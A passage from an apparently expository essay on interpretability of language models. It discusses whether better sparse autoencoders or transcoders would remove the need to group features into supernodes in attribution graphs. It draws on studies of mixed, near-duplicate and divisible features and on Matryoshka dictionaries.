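The penalty could also break up features that researchers want to keep. A feature for Michael Jordan might be easy to rebuild from features for basketball, athletes and the name "Michael". If the penalty removed it, the graph would contain those features instead, and researchers would have to group them to talk about Michael Jordan. Levinson accepts that a composite feature, such as one for Einstein, may still belong in a dictionary.

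### Do the most active features have clear meanings?

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found a slight tendency for mixed features to be strong rather than weak, so the mixing matters more than it would if those features were mostly weak. They argue that a dictionary's features should be atomic interpretable units, the basic items to which an explanation assigns influence. From this they derive five requirements: each feature has one meaning, no two features duplicate each other, the features together cover all the relevant concepts, every feature gets used, and only a few are active at a time.

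The researchers then evaluated over 600 autoencoders of seven types, sampling more than 28,000 features. For each feature, a language model wrote a description, and a judge model used that description to rank three texts by how strongly they activated the feature. Guessing would get the order right one time in six. The researchers sorted features by dominance, which is a feature's average share of the total activation on an input. The judge got the order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% of the time for the rest.

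The difference is small, but it appeared in 65% of the autoencoders and persisted when the researchers matched features by how often they fire. Features in the top quarter also had more near-duplicates, with about 1.6 times as many links to features with similar output directions as the average active feature.

Zhang and Wang describe dominant features as the ones that contribute most to the model's computation, but their measure adds up activations. In attribution graphs, a feature's activation predicted its effect on the output less well than its edges did, so the most dominant features may not be the most influential. Zhang and Wang's result still suggests that researchers can't get rid of mixed features by keeping only the strongly active ones.

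The study also gives an example of near-duplicate features. In an autoencoder for the small model Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in the test, but only seven times together. Yet their output directions are similar, and adding either to the model raised the score of the same word, "aim", by a similar amount. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. A graph for one prompt would usually contain only one of the two, so it would rarely reveal the duplication. Someone comparing prompts would still need to group them, as with the features that make Claude 3.5 Haiku say "during".

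One proposed solution is a Matryoshka autoencoder. It learns nested dictionaries of features in several sizes, so that a small set of features must roughly reconstruct the data by itself and the larger sets add detail. Ameisen and colleagues mention it as a possible way for broad and narrow features to coexist. A researcher could then choose the "US cities" level or the "New York" level without grouping features by hand.

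In Zhang and Wang's tests, Matryoshka autoencoders didn't have noticeably clearer features. They scored 61.6% for the most dominant quarter and between 64.5% and 66.5% for the others, close to the average for all types. The test didn't measure whether a dictionary contains both a broad concept and its special cases, so these scores don't count against using Matryoshka autoencoders to organise levels of detail. But there is little reason to expect them to separate unrelated meanings.

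### Is there one right set of features?

If atoms exist and researchers can find them, the optimistic view gives researchers a clear goal. Leask and colleagues doubt that autoencoders can find them. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts, and they tested for completeness and indivisibility.

Researchers tested completeness by moving features from larger dictionaries for GPT-2 Small into smaller ones. If adding a feature improves the reconstruction, the smaller dictionary was missing something. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 features had one for "make sure", but the dictionary of 768 had nothing similar. Of the 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary.

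To test whether features can be divided, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 already learned features, a method Levinson later turned into a training penalty. The second autoencoder represented each feature with an average of about four parts from a list of 2,304. The Einstein feature broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time.

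The decomposition is far from complete, since the parts explain only 55% of the variation in the directions. Some parts are also odd, such as the one for Californian cities in the feature for the Android operating system. But the Einstein example helps in thinking about supernodes because its parts are facets that would matter on different prompts, such as the part for science on a physics question and the part for the letter E on an acronym prompt. A graph built from such parts could show directly which facet connects the members of a group.

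The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Peng and colleagues would expect small dictionaries to miss concepts, and they would explain the divisible features as blends caused by too few features or too strict a limit on activity. But their evidence for atoms is incomplete, because they use the features of their largest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms and can't rule out that a still larger dictionary would divide those features too. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries. They recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, which also means choosing a level of detail.

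Even with a canonical set of features, researchers would probably still need to group them. Raw neurons are already the same for everyone who studies a given model, and no training run can split or absorb them. Ameisen and colleagues say that graphs built from neurons can still be useful. But *ADAG* still had to sort neurons into clusters, and the pipeline from Patel and colleagues had to handle about three times as many neurons as transcoder features. Researchers who agree on the units can still have too many to read, and they still have to work out which of the units' facets matter.

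Atoms would create a similar problem. In their largest dictionary for one of the embedding models, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs in which one feature is a special case of another. One chain of these pairs runs from "music" to "jazz" to "John Coltrane", and a text about Coltrane should activate all three features. If a language model's features worked the same way, a perfect dictionary would produce several related nodes for Michael Jordan, and an explanation would have to either show them separately or group them.

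### Which members would disappear?

Each improvement would affect different members of a supernode. None of the three 2026 studies tested its features in attribution graphs, so most entries in this table are inferences.

| Change | Near-duplicates | Broader or related concepts | Unrelated meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | Fewer repeats across layers | Remain | Remain |
| Smaller dictionary | Fewer, because concepts split less | Remain | Probably more |
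| Larger dictionary with more active features | Fewer, if they are blends with a shared part | Remain, and some may return | Probably fewer |
| Penalty on features made of parts | Possibly fewer | Probably more | Fewer, if the ingredients are common |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | A broad feature could stand in for them | Remain, sorted by level | No clear change |

The optimistic view is most convincing for unrelated meanings. If the "synergy" feature is a blend, nothing about the model requires it, and a better transcoder might replace it with one feature for synergy and another for Michael Jordan. The Michael Jordan feature would then belong in the group without special justification. Using a smaller dictionary to avoid near-duplicates would make this split less likely, because more concepts would have to share a feature.

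The case that better features would make grouping unnecessary is much weaker for the other members. The model has to process the first name before it can recognise the person, so a "Michael" feature is not a defect. Even if the three "digital" features on the acronym prompt were all perfectly clean, a researcher would have the same reason to group them. A dictionary with a separate feature for words that begin with D might make that group unnecessary, but a different question about the same word would need a different feature.

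Researchers could measure how much of today's grouping compensates for flawed features by tracing the Michael Jordan prompt with transcoders of different sizes and sparsity levels. For each transcoder, they could sort the members of each supernode into the three kinds and add up each kind's share of the arrow to basketball. If the share from features with unrelated meanings fell as the transcoders improved while the total stayed about the same, the mixed features had been substituting for cleaner ones. If the total also fell, some of the influence credited to Michael Jordan may have come from the mixing of meanings itself.
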